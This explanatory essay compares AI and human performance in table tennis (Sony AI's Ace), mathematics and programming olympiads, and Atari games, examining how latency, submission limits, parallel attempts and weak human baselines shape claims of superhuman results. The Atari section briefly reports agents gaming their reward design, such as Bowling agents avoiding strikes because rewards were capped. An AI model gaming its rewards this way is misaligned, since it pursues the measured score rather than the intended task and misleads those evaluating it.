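Ace, a robot arm that Sony AI built to play table tennis, has a body quite unlike its opponents', whereas Swift raced with a drone of the same weight, shape and propulsion as its rivals' drones. Ace responds to the ball several times faster than an elite player can. But in the April 2025 matches that first made it known, people could swing harder, put more spin on the ball and reach more of the floor. A year later it was beating ranked professionals.

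### How Ace sees and hits the ball

Table tennis is difficult for a robot because the ball is fast and spins. Spin makes the ball curve in the air and changes the direction of its bounce, so a player who misjudges it will often miss the table. According to Sony AI's project website, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, the ball can travel faster than 20 metres a second and turn more than 160 times a second.

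Ace follows the ball with 12 sensors placed around the court. Nine are cameras that take 200 pictures a second, and a computer combines their views to locate the ball to within millimetres. The other three are event-based sensors, which record only changes in brightness and so can follow motion that would blur an ordinary picture. Moving mirrors keep them aimed at the ball. These sensors measure the ball's spin up to 700 times a second by tracking its printed logo, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026).

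The racket is mounted on an arm with eight joints, two that slide the base across the floor and six that rotate. Sony AI trained the arm's control program entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Every 32 ms, the program uses the last 15 estimates of the ball's position and spin to plan the arm's next movement. Another program selects the type of shot to attempt, such as one with heavy topspin.

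Sony's team broke down the delay between a change in the ball's flight and the arm's response:

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The cameras capture an image (8.0 ms), and software finds the ball (1.9 ms) and works out its position (0.3 ms) | 10.2 ms |
| Deciding | The program chooses a movement and checks that the arm can stop safely without hitting anything | 5.0 ms |
| Moving | The command reaches the motors (2.0 ms) and they respond (3.0 ms) | 5.0 ms |
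| Total | | 20.2 ms |

The team compares Ace's latency of about 20 ms with 232 ms for elite table tennis players, a figure from an earlier laboratory study. The 20 ms leaves out the time a change may have to wait for Ace's next decision. Ace makes a decision every 32 ms, so that wait averages 16 ms and brings its typical reaction latency to about 36 ms, roughly a sixth of the human figure.

Ace's faster reaction gives it more time to move. Top players hit the ball an average of 0.66 seconds after their opponent does, according to earlier research cited in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026). Someone who starts to respond after 232 ms has about 0.43 seconds left, while Ace has about 0.62.

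Good players can read the opponent's body and racket and begin to move before the ball leaves the racket. *Analysis of Technical–Tactical Actions in High-Level Table Tennis Players* describes their play as automated and anticipatory. Ace's arm controller receives no data about the opponent, so on this point people have more information than the robot. The 232 ms figure therefore overstates the human handicap in ordinary rallies.

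Reaction times matter more when the ball does something unexpected. If a ball clips the net and continues at 5 metres a second, it reaches the end of the table, 1.37 metres away, in 0.27 seconds. A person who reacts in 232 ms then has about 40 ms to move the racket, while Ace has about 240 ms. Sony AI (2026) reports in its press release that Ace reacted quickly to balls that bounced off the net.

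### The first matches and the players' physical advantages

In April 2025, Ace played seven people in Tokyo under the rules of Japan's professional league, with licensed umpires. Five opponents were what Sony calls elite players, who had more than ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week. The other two, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, were professionals. Ace won three of the five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a summary of the paper Sony's team published in *Nature*.

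All three matches that Ace won against elite players went to a deciding third game, and it lost the other two without winning a game. It won six of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals.

The team also recorded the highest values that each side reached:

| Measure | Human players | Ace |
|---|---|---|
| Racket speed when hitting the ball | Over 20 m/s (estimate) | 11.5 m/s |
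| Ball speed after a return | 25.9 m/s | 16.4 m/s |
| Ball spin after a return | 138 turns a second | 95 turns a second |
| Ball spin after a serve | 118 turns a second | 60 turns a second |
| Floor area used | 4.3 × 2.4 m | 2.3 × 2.4 m |

The human column combines the best performances of several people, so no single opponent necessarily had all these advantages. Even so, the robot was clearly the weaker hitter and could not have won by overpowering its opponents.

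Sony intended the robot's body to be comparable to a person's. Michael Spranger, Sony AI's president, told the Associated Press that it would be easy to build a superhuman table tennis machine that sucks in the ball and fires it back faster than anyone could return it. He wanted Ace to win through decisions, tactics and "to some extent, skill" (O'Brien, 2026, *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*). Mukai and colleagues used motion-capture recordings of two advanced players' strokes to decide how far the racket had to reach, and chose a top racket speed of 20 m/s to match an elite smash.

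Ace's body still gives it one advantage over people, because its arm is symmetrical and so has no forehand or backhand and no weaker side.

It is harder to show that Ace won through decisions and tactics, as Spranger had hoped. In many of the April games, Ace used one fixed way of playing. In others it chose its shots at random from a set, or by simple rules based on the spin of the incoming ball. Only the games against the professionals used a model trained on human play to pick the shot most likely to win the point. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said that most of the learning had gone into skill, meaning how to move the joints and strike the ball, and that tactics and strategy could still improve. The wins over elite players are therefore mainly evidence that Ace sees and hits the ball accurately.

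Serving is a partial exception. Ace won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who together won eight from theirs, even though its serves were slightly slower on average (6.9 m/s against 7.3 m/s) and had a little less spin. This was partly due to variety. Against elite players, Ace chose a serve it had not used recently, with a different type of spin from the last one. It used about 13 different serves in a match, each fewer than two times on average, so opponents had little chance to learn any of them. Against professionals, it favoured the serves that had won points so far, and won only four points directly. The professionals were also better players, so the lower figure can't be attributed to the change in method alone.

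Ace needed an exception to the serving rules because players normally toss the ball with their free hand and Ace has only one arm. It tosses the ball from a small cup beside the racket instead. Mukai and colleagues note that officials may allow one-handed serves for players with a physical disability. Opponents may also have found Ace's unfamiliar serving motion harder to read than a human's.

### Professional opponents in 2026

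In December 2025 Ace beat a professional for the first time and lost to another. It then played eight more professionals between February and April 2026. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of nine sessions, each with two to four best-of-three matches:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 17 February | 3 of 3 | No |
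| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 26 February | 3 of 4 | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 4 March | 0 of 3 | No |
| Shiomi, second session | 32 (women) | 18 March | 2 of 2 | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 18 March | 2 of 2 | No |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 25 March | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 25 March | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 25 March | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 21 April | 2 of 2 | Yes |

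Ace won 17 of the 24 matches and beat every opponent except Ono at least once. Mukai and colleagues write that it beat eight of nine professionals, which matches the table only if Shiomi counts twice.

The win over Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals from the women's team event, drew the most attention. Ace beat her 11–6, 11–3 and then 11–3, 11–7. Her ranking of fifth dates from 2017, and by April 2026 she was 31st. Kihara, at 26th, was the highest-ranked opponent at the time of play.

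Ace won 13 of its 14 matches against women and 4 of its 10 against men. After playing it, Hirano guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a stronger serve or more power could break through its defence. Sony AI's measurements fit her explanation. By 2026 Ace's shots were about as fast as the professionals', but it could not match their heaviest spin. Power can't explain all the results, though, because Ono won all three of his matches and two weeks later Okano, who was ranked higher, lost both of his.

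#### What changed since April 2025

Sony AI made many improvements between the *Nature* matches and these. It fitted stronger motors to two joints, made the base more than 4 kg lighter, enlarged the neural networks and trained them on shots from professional players. Mukai and colleagues measured a peak racket speed of 22 m/s, whereas the 2025 robot had reached 19.8 m/s, and only while moving back into position after a shot.

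The time Ace needed to detect the ball fell from about 10 to 8.5 ms between the two versions. That 1.5 ms gain cannot explain how Ace went from losing both its matches against professionals to winning most of them, so the improvement must have come almost entirely from the stronger arm and better training. But this only explains the change between versions, both of which reacted far faster than any person.

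#### What the match format leaves open

Five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires. This seems to have made little difference, since Ace won ten of 14 matches in those sessions and seven of ten in the others. But the ten matches with outside umpires are a small sample. If Ace had an even chance of winning each one, it would win seven or more about 17% of the time.

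Every opponent was playing Ace for the first time, except Shiomi in her second session. Hirano said she couldn't use her usual mind games, such as attacking more when an opponent seemed discouraged. Guilherme Maeda, who worked on Ace's serves, said new opponents sometimes reveal flaws the team had not seen.

Ryuzaki may have found weaknesses in Ace's play. He lost his first match against it 11–3, 11–2. If Sony AI lists the matches in the order he played them, he then won the next two. Shiomi's results point the other way. She won one of four matches in February and neither of her two in March. Neither player's results show how Ace would do against a professional who had studied it for months, as professionals study each other.

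The matches were also short, which gave opponents less time to adapt. Ace won two games 11–10, so a game could end at 11 points with a one-point lead, whereas standard international rules require a lead of two.

### What the ablations tested

The team ran its ablations on a benchmark built from the April matches, because playing new matches for each version of Ace would have been slow. The benchmark contained sensor recordings of 139 serves and 484 other shots by the human players. Each version of the controller received these recordings as if it were in the match, and a simulation calculated how the arm would have moved and where the ball would have gone. The score was the share of balls that the robot returned. The team trained each version three times because results vary between training runs.

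- **Sensor frequency.** The team cut the rate of measurements to a half and then a quarter, in both training and testing. The return rate fell steadily.
- **Spin measurement.** Without spin data the return rate dropped a lot, but the robot still returned over 65% of the shots. It could partly infer the spin from the way the ball curved.
- **Action frequency.** Ace normally chooses a new movement about 31 times a second. Half and a quarter of that rate gave worse results, and so did double. The team suggests that more frequent decisions make the learning problem harder.

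The first two results show that Ace's unusual sensors contribute to its strength. Even a modest drop in the return rate compounds over a rally. For example, a player who returns 75% of shots will return four in a row about 32% of the time, compared with about 18% for a player who returns 65%. The action-frequency result resembles the one for AlphaStar, whose agents also got worse when DeepMind let them act faster.

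The benchmark counts returned balls, so a weak return that gives the opponent an easy smash scores as well as a winning shot. The recorded players also could not respond to what each new version did.

The team trained versions of Ace's controller with two and four times the normal sensor delay, but tested all of them with the normal delay. The versions trained with longer delays did worse and less consistently, which shows that the simulation should use the same delay as the real robot. The test doesn't show how well Ace would play with slower reactions, because no version was tested with slower sensors. Even the largest delay in training was only about 40 ms, compared with 232 ms for humans.

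So nobody has shown how Ace would perform at human latency. For GT Sophy, Sony AI trained and tested agents with delays of up to 250 ms, though only on an empty track. Similar delays would probably hurt Ace's performance more, since the opponent changes the ball's path with every shot. A fair test would also have to let the delayed robot see the opponent's body and racket, which people watch to make up for their slow reactions.

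### When reflexes are part of the game

Fast reactions are part of what table tennis tests. Players hit the ball more than 30 times a minute, and *Analysis of Technical–Tactical Actions in High-Level Table Tennis Players* calls it one of the fastest sports. The rules specify the table, the net and the ball but don't limit how quickly a player may respond, and a person who wins through unusually quick reactions isn't considered to have won unfairly. Ace's speed should therefore count in full if a forecaster is asking when a robot will beat professionals at table tennis.

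StarCraft II also rewards speed, so it differs from table tennis in degree. The cases differ mostly in the claim the developers wanted to support. AlphaStar's quick, precise clicking mattered because DeepMind had credited its wins to strategic decisions. Speed is already part of the claim that a robot can see, move and hit well enough to beat a professional.

Peter Dürr, who leads the project, said in Sony's press release that Ace matched or exceeded people in "reaction time and decision making". The latency figures prove the claim about reaction time, but proving the one about decision making would require a test in which Ace and its opponents were equally fast. Stone's remark that Ace's tactics could improve suggests that the team doesn't regard decisions as its main strength.

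Ace's speed may also shape how it plays. It tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, which leaves the opponent less time to respond. Dürr said this habit emerged in training and that the team doesn't particularly like it, since it may limit the variety of Ace's shots. People react more slowly, so they would find this style harder to sustain.

The cameras raise a separate objection. John Billingsley, a retired engineering professor who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, told the Associated Press that he did not want to belittle the achievement but that Sony had gone at the task "mob-handed". He thought a person with two eyes had little chance against so much equipment. A player sees the ball from one moving position, whereas Ace sees it from all around the court. Ace would lose this advantage at an ordinary table without the installed cameras. That may not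 matter for a forecast about factory robots, because a factory can install cameras around a workstation, but it matters a lot for robots that have to work in unfamiliar places.

The humanoid robots in the first table tennis contest at the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, still depended on outside cameras. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that they had no cameras of their own and tracked the game with ten motion-capture cameras around the table. One of them exchanged 20 shots with Ding at the opening ceremony, but this was an exhibition. In *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, Luo Ping, who led the University of Hong Kong's team, recalled that Ding was feeding the robot balls to make the rally last, though he was surprised by how far it stepped to reach some of them. His team had also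 built a humanoid system that tracks the ball outdoors with its own sensors. That system had rallied with the world champion Chen Meng, but the newspaper mentions no competitive match between them.

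## Mathematics and programming contests: time, attempts and parallel work (2024–2026)

Written contests remove almost all interface advantages, such as Ace's cameras and quick reactions, because every contestant reads the same questions and hands in written answers. The match format still matters, because rules written for people can affect a program differently when it runs as thousands of copies at once. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems rose from the middle of the field to first place in these contests. Early in that rise, OpenAI measured how much one rule had limited its system's performance.

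### How the rules turn ability into a score

Most of the results come from three annual contests. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) are for secondary school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams.

| | IMO | IOI | ICPC World Finals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestant | One student | One student | Three students sharing one computer |
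| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Task | Six proofs | Six programs | Twelve programs (in 2025) |
| Scoring | Markers give each proof up to 7 points | A computer tests each program and gives up to 100 points | A program passes every test or earns nothing |
| Attempts | One script per problem | Up to 50 submissions per problem | A wrong submission costs 20 minutes if the team later solves the problem |

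Each IOI problem contains several subtasks, which are versions with different limits on the input. For each subtask, a contestant keeps the best score from any submission, so a slow program that handles only small inputs still earns some of the marks.

A five-hour limit restricts how long a student can think, but a computer system's owners can add hardware to fit more computation into the same five hours. The cap of 50 submissions hardly affects most students, who could not write 50 serious programs in the 100 minutes they have per problem, but it is a much tighter limit for a system that writes 10,000.

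The rule that a contestant works alone is the hardest to translate. Developers often use parallel sampling, which means giving a model the same problem many times and collecting separate answers. If a single attempt has a chance *p* of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, it has about a 5% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts and a more than 99.99% chance in 10,000.

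The model, a separate program written by its developers, or the contest's judges, if the rules let the system submit everything, must then pick out a correct answer. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 programs are correct. Submitting 50 at random finds a correct one about 5% of the time. If the system first discards 99% of the wrong programs and keeps the correct ones, only about 110 are left, and 50 random submissions will almost always include a correct one. A submission limit therefore matters less the better a system checks its own work.

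### The submission limit at the 2024 olympiad

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the company's entry in the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training in programming. Like the students, the system had ten hours for the six problems and 50 submissions per problem.

The developers split each problem into its subtasks and gave the model a separate document for each one. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs per subtask, along with code to generate random test inputs. The system ran the candidates on 256 of these inputs and grouped programs whose outputs all matched. Grouping helps because correct programs agree, while incorrect ones often fail in different ways. The system ranked the groups with a formula the team had tuned on earlier olympiads, then submitted the best program from the top group, starting with the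 hardest subtasks.

| System | Submissions allowed | How the system chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random (average) | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Grouping and ranking | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection strategy | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | The 50 that used the most computation, out of 1,024 | 395.64 |

The gold medal threshold was about 360. o1-ioi therefore placed at the 49th percentile under the official rules, just short of a bronze medal, but would have scored just above the gold threshold under the relaxed rule. The difference is 149 points, or 41% of the higher score. The model had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the ranking method recovered only 57 of the 206 points that separate random choice from submitting everything.

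A student would have gained almost nothing from 10,000 submissions, so the relaxed score should not be compared with a student's medal. But the format also contributed to the 213 points, since no student can choose from thousands of finished programs or have someone else divide up the questions. The paper gives no score for o1-ioi with a single attempt.

About five months after the olympiad, OpenAI published results showing that its next model, o3, scored 33.5 points more under the 50-submission limit than o1-ioi had without it. o3 worked from the whole problem and used a tenth as many samples. Instead of relying on a hand-built ranking method, it often wrote a slow but reliable program to check its fast one. OpenAI ran this test after the contest, but o3's training data ended before the contest took place.

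From the first system to the second, the score under the official limit rose by about 183 points in five months. At that pace, the 149 points that o1-ioi lost to the limit were equal to about four months of progress. A forecaster who dismissed o1-ioi's score of 362 because it broke the rules would have been right about what the system could do in a real contest, but badly wrong about the following year if they also concluded that gold was far away.

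### What extra attempts are worth

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports single-attempt scores, which OpenAI left out. The Nvidia team trained two language models for programming contests, the small Nano-CC and the larger Ultra-CC, and tested them on the 2025 IOI problems, where gold required 438.3 points.

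| Model | One attempt per problem | Best of 200 attempts | 50 submissions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano before contest training | 130 | 272 | Not given |
| Nano-CC | 291 | 461 | 468 |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 505 | 502 |

Contest training added 161 points to the small model's single-attempt result, and allowing 200 attempts added another 170. The "best of 200" column does not apply the submission limit. The results in the last column stay within the limit by using five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, the system submits ten that differ as much as possible, and the next round builds on their scores.

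Both models reached gold with many attempts but not with one. A single attempt is too harsh a test because students also see their scores and revise. A fair comparison with a student would give Nano-CC a score between 291 and 468. Many attempts are normal for such entries. Another model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), could use up to 50 rounds of 40 candidate programs on each subtask of the same olympiad.

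In 2026 Nvidia ran a system based on Ultra-CC during the IOI itself, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 points, while the best student scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. Ficek and colleagues describe this as the first time an AI system had outscored every human on an IOI problem set. The system had no internet access and kept to the students' time and submission limits, but the run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it.

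The team used up to 760 Nvidia processors and allowed up to 1,800 candidate programs per problem, from which it submitted 50. It also deliberately stored the model's numbers less precisely, which cut the model's single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points but made it run 3.7 times as fast. The team judged that many weaker attempts were worth more than fewer good ones, an option that students don't have.

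After its 2026 win, the team repeated the contest five times with its standard method, which uses fewer candidates, and scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.72. Typical runs beat the best student, so the win did not depend on one lucky run, but the weakest run fell about three points short of that student's score. The team says the result compares whole systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

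### Gold at the 2025 mathematical olympiad

The AI results at the IMO followed the contest's own conditions more closely in 2025 than in 2024. That year, a Google DeepMind system scored 28 out of 42, the highest silver-medal score. But Marcus (2025) points out in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that people had to prepare the questions for the 2024 system by hand, and that it ran past the time limit.

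In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the threshold for gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked from the official problem statements in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that the two systems solved the same five problems and missed the sixth.

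Neither company announced how much computing power it used, although OpenAI credited its result partly to scaling up computation while the model worked on its answers. Publicly available models at the time did far worse on the same problems. Marcus reports that the best averaged 13 points and none reached bronze.

The grading also differed from what students go through. At the IMO, the leader of each national team argues for the students' marks in front of the official markers. Evan Chen, who has worked as a marker, says people jokingly call this an "organized fight". According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists marked each of OpenAI's proofs separately and then agreed on a score. In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of that year's graders objected to any claim that AI solutions were "officially graded", because consulting a few individual markers is not the same as the official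 process. Both systems scored exactly at the gold threshold, so losing one point would have meant silver. But each had five complete proofs and a blank or failed sixth, so the graders had few borderline decisions to make.

### Tao's argument about changed conditions

Terence Tao, a mathematician and IMO gold medallist, responded to the 2025 announcements on Mastodon by asking what would happen to a human team's results if its leader changed the conditions. The leader might give the students days for each problem, or put them in a machine that squeezes months of thinking into the session. The leader might rewrite the questions beforehand, or let the students use computer algebra and the internet. All six students might work on the same problem and submit only the best answer. If none of them found a good one, the team might quietly withdraw without anyone knowing it had entered.

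The students would still have written every solution, but a team that could not reach bronze under normal rules might reach gold under some of these. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI results with each other or with human results unless someone other than the competitors sets the test conditions in advance.

A calculation shows how much pooling could raise a score. A student who has a 30% chance of solving each of the six problems, and who scores 7 points or nothing on each, has an expected score of 12.6, below bronze. If six such students work separately and always hand in a correct proof when one of them has it, the chance of solving each problem rises to 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, and the expected score rises to 37, above the 2025 gold threshold. This exaggerates the gain, because a problem that one student can't solve tends to be hard for the others too. Scientific American's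 *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* makes the same comparison for AI models that write many solutions and then choose the strongest.

Several AI entries had features like the ones Tao described:

| Change to a human team's conditions | Similar feature of an AI entry |
|---|---|
| Extra time for each problem | Google DeepMind's 2024 IMO system ran past the limit |
| Months of thinking squeezed into the session | Nvidia used up to 760 processors at the 2026 IOI |
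| The leader rewrites the questions | People prepared the 2024 IMO questions by hand; o1-ioi received each subtask separately |
| The team hands in only its best answers | o1-ioi submitted 50 of its thousands of programs |
| The team withdraws without notice if it does badly | Unknown, because companies choose whether to announce a score |

Tao did not claim that any particular score was inflated, and his argument does not show how large any inflation might be. The sixth problem of 2025 suggests a limit on the effect. Repeated attempts don't help if each has no chance of success, and neither company solved that problem, however much computation it used. Some students did solve it. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* notes that China's team alone had three perfect scores.

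### Programming finals in 2025

Two months after the olympiad, the ICPC World Finals showed that the number of submissions was becoming less important. OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. According to an OpenAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems, and it needed nine submissions for the hardest one. Eight wrong answers add 160 penalty minutes, but penalty time only breaks ties between teams that solve the same number of problems.

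The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system received the same PDF and had the same five hours as the students. The system used GPT-5 and an experimental model, and it chose which answers to submit without a special selection program. A year earlier, o1-ioi had lost most of its points at that step. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model solved 10 problems, enough for second place among the university teams.

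The parallel work may still have mattered. A human team has one keyboard among three people, so two must plan on paper while the third types, whereas a group of models can all write code at once. OpenAI did not announce how many drafts its models wrote for each submitted answer, so outsiders cannot calculate the effect as Ficek and colleagues did for Nvidia's models.

A human still won one major contest in 2025, the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions, holds the finals every year. The algorithm division has problems with exact solutions, while the heuristic division sets one open-ended problem that nobody can solve perfectly, and contestants compete for the best score. OpenAI sponsored the 2025 event and entered a model in the heuristic division. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in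 the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model worked for ten hours without help, under the same rules as the human finalists. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end.

This format suited a machine in at least one way, because programs do not tire. PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed (for now!) says former OpenAI employee* quotes Dębiak as saying he had slept ten hours in three days. His win is evidence that in 2025 the best people could still find better ideas than a model with equal time, but it was a close result in a single final with one problem and could easily have gone the other way.

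Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, later reported that its agent had won a regular AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, using $1,300 worth of computing. Developers rarely publish such costs. The sum is more than a person would spend to enter a contest, but far too little to suggest that winning one takes a huge data centre.

### The 2026 editions

*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that a year later AtCoder's organisers chose a heuristic problem they expected to favour people, but OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin. Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. If he is right, much of the margin came from speed, and the win is more useful for forecasting how long a project will take than for forecasting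 whether AI can find solutions that people can't.

The algorithm division is better evidence on difficulty. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours, and none of the 12 human finalists solved problems C or E. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system scored 8,300 and the best person 4,300. The system had no internet access and consisted of a model with a small program around it that increased the computation it could use. It failed several times on problem D before solving it after about three hours. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the company's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

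A model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports that a Huawei system also got full marks. RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest of its family, and the company said it would release it openly. Once it does, outsiders can run the model with one, ten or a thousand attempts and measure how much the extra attempts improve its score.

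The jump from 35 to 42 is a poor measure of a year's progress because the questions change. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, argues that the exam varies so much from year to year that an exact comparison of AI models across years is essentially impossible. A full score also hides any further improvement. *UMN Team Advances to ICPC World Finals in Dubai* (University of Minnesota, 2026) gives November as the date of the 2026 ICPC finals, but no AI company appears to have announced a result from them.

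### Problems without a contest

Shortly after the 2025 gold medals, the mathematician Daniel Litt warned against reading too much into them, pointing out that IMO contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, while good research takes months or years (quoted in Willison 2025). Measures that rate AI tasks by how long they take humans rest on the same intuition. Litt listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles, but said some of them might be overcome soon.

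Litt's point about contests still holds. A medal is weak evidence that a system can solve research problems, because the step from a 90-minute problem to a research problem is large. By late 2026, however, AI systems had solved major open problems.

None of the format advantages in this section can explain a proof of that kind. Mathematicians may work on an open problem for decades, with no limit on attempts, tools or teamwork, so the format favours people far more than any contest does. An open problem also lacks a contest problem's guarantee that a short solution exists. Generous marking can't explain the result either, because a proof is right or wrong and other mathematicians will check it line by line.

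Parallel attempts probably helped with research too, but they don't distort results there, because failed attempts at an open problem carry no penalty. A system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that passes a check. Of OpenAI's 2024 figures for o1-ioi, the 213 points were the right measure of the model as a contestant. The 362 points were the better guide to what it could contribute to work in which answers are easy to check, such as proofs that a computer can verify or programs with thorough tests. The 213 points remain the better guide for work in which a wrong answer could cause serious harm or is hard to detect.

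One of Tao's conditions does apply to research. A company can try many open problems and announce only the ones it solves, just as a team can withdraw from an olympiad without notice. A proof of a famous conjecture shows that AI can solve a problem of that difficulty, but not how often it succeeds. To estimate the success rate, a forecaster would need a list of problems fixed in advance and a record of the failures.

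A proof of an open problem is better evidence that AI can do hard mathematics than any contest score, so it now matters much less how far those scores should be discounted for extra time, attempts and parallel work. The discount still applies to claims about efficiency. A score of 535 from 760 processors does not mean that one copy of the model, working alone for ten hours, is a better programmer than the student who scored 498.

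## Atari games and medical diagnosis: when the human side is handicapped

The students and programmers who faced AI systems in the contests of 2024 to 2026 were among the best in the world, and many had trained for years. Other claims of superhuman performance compare AI with weaker human baselines. A human baseline is handicapped when the test conditions keep people well below their normal performance, either because they lack practice or because they have to work without their usual help. The AI can then win by a very large margin even without an interface advantage. Atari video games are an example of the first problem and medical diagnosis of the second.

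### DeepMind's games tester

In 2015 DeepMind reported that its Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 home console from the screen image and the score, played about as well as a professional games tester.

The tester practised each game for about two hours, while DQN practised each for the equivalent of about 38 days. The tester then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each, and DeepMind averaged the scores. The tester could not pause, save or reload, and played with the sound off because DQN received no sound.

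Turning off the sound matched the two sides' inputs, but it also removed cues that people use. The short practice time probably mattered more. Professional testers learn quickly and have broad experience, but enthusiasts spend years on a single Atari game, and two hours is not enough to discover most of its tricks.

Researchers combine results from many games with the human-normalised score, which measures how far an agent has moved from random play towards the tester's level:

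human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

"Random" is the score of a program that presses buttons at random. An agent that matches that score gets 0%, and one that matches the human tester gets 100%.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists scores of 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for the tester and 401.2 for DQN:

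100% × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 1,327%

DQN therefore appears to be 13 times as good as a professional at Breakout. But the world record is 864 points, and if it replaces the tester's score in the formula, DQN gets 46%.

The formula also exaggerates scores when the tester barely beats random play, because it divides by the gap between the two. In Video Pinball, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), random play scored 16,257 points and the tester 17,668. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, scored 309,942, or 20,814% under the formula. The same score is only 0.3% of the way from random play to the world record of more than 89 million.

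*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) started each game from a position taken from human play. At Video Pinball, the human scored 15,641 points, fewer than the 20,452 from random play. The formula then divides by a negative number, so better agents get lower percentages. The paper's percentages fit a version that ignores the minus sign, but even then DQN received −4.65% for scoring 20,228 points, more than the human.

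### World records as the baseline

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed comparing agents with human world records, which they found for 58 games. They first scored the records with the usual formula. The median was 4,400%, so in half the games the record holder was at least 44 times as far above random play as the tester. The mean was 99,300%, but Video Pinball alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of it, which is a good reason to distrust means on this scale.

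Rainbow, then one of the strongest agents, had a median score of about 200% measured against the tester but 4.2% measured against the records. It beat the record in only two games.

Toromanoff and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to poor decisions. Slow reactions could not explain it, since Rainbow could choose a new action about 15 times a second. In River Raid, agents shot fuel containers for immediate points instead of collecting the fuel to fly longer. In Bowling, agents learned to avoid strikes because training capped each reward at one point, so knocking pins down one at a time earned more than a perfect game.

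World records are a harsh baseline in one respect, because a record is the best single game anyone has reported, while Toromanoff and colleagues averaged an agent's score over 100 consecutive games. An agent that played exactly like the record holder would therefore usually score below 100% of the record. A dedicated expert's average score would lie between the tester's result and the record, but nobody has collected such averages for all the games.

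### Time limits

Researchers usually stopped each game after 5 or 30 minutes of play, while record holders had played for several hours. This cap makes many records unreachable and hides differences between agents. In Atlantis, a strong agent never dies and scores at a steady rate, so a 30-minute game gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one with no difference in skill.

Toromanoff and colleagues removed the cap and ended a game early only if the agent went five minutes without scoring. They tested Rainbow and their own improved version, Rainbow-IQN:

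| Time limit | Rainbow: median share of record | Rainbow: records beaten | Rainbow-IQN: median share of record | Rainbow-IQN: records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
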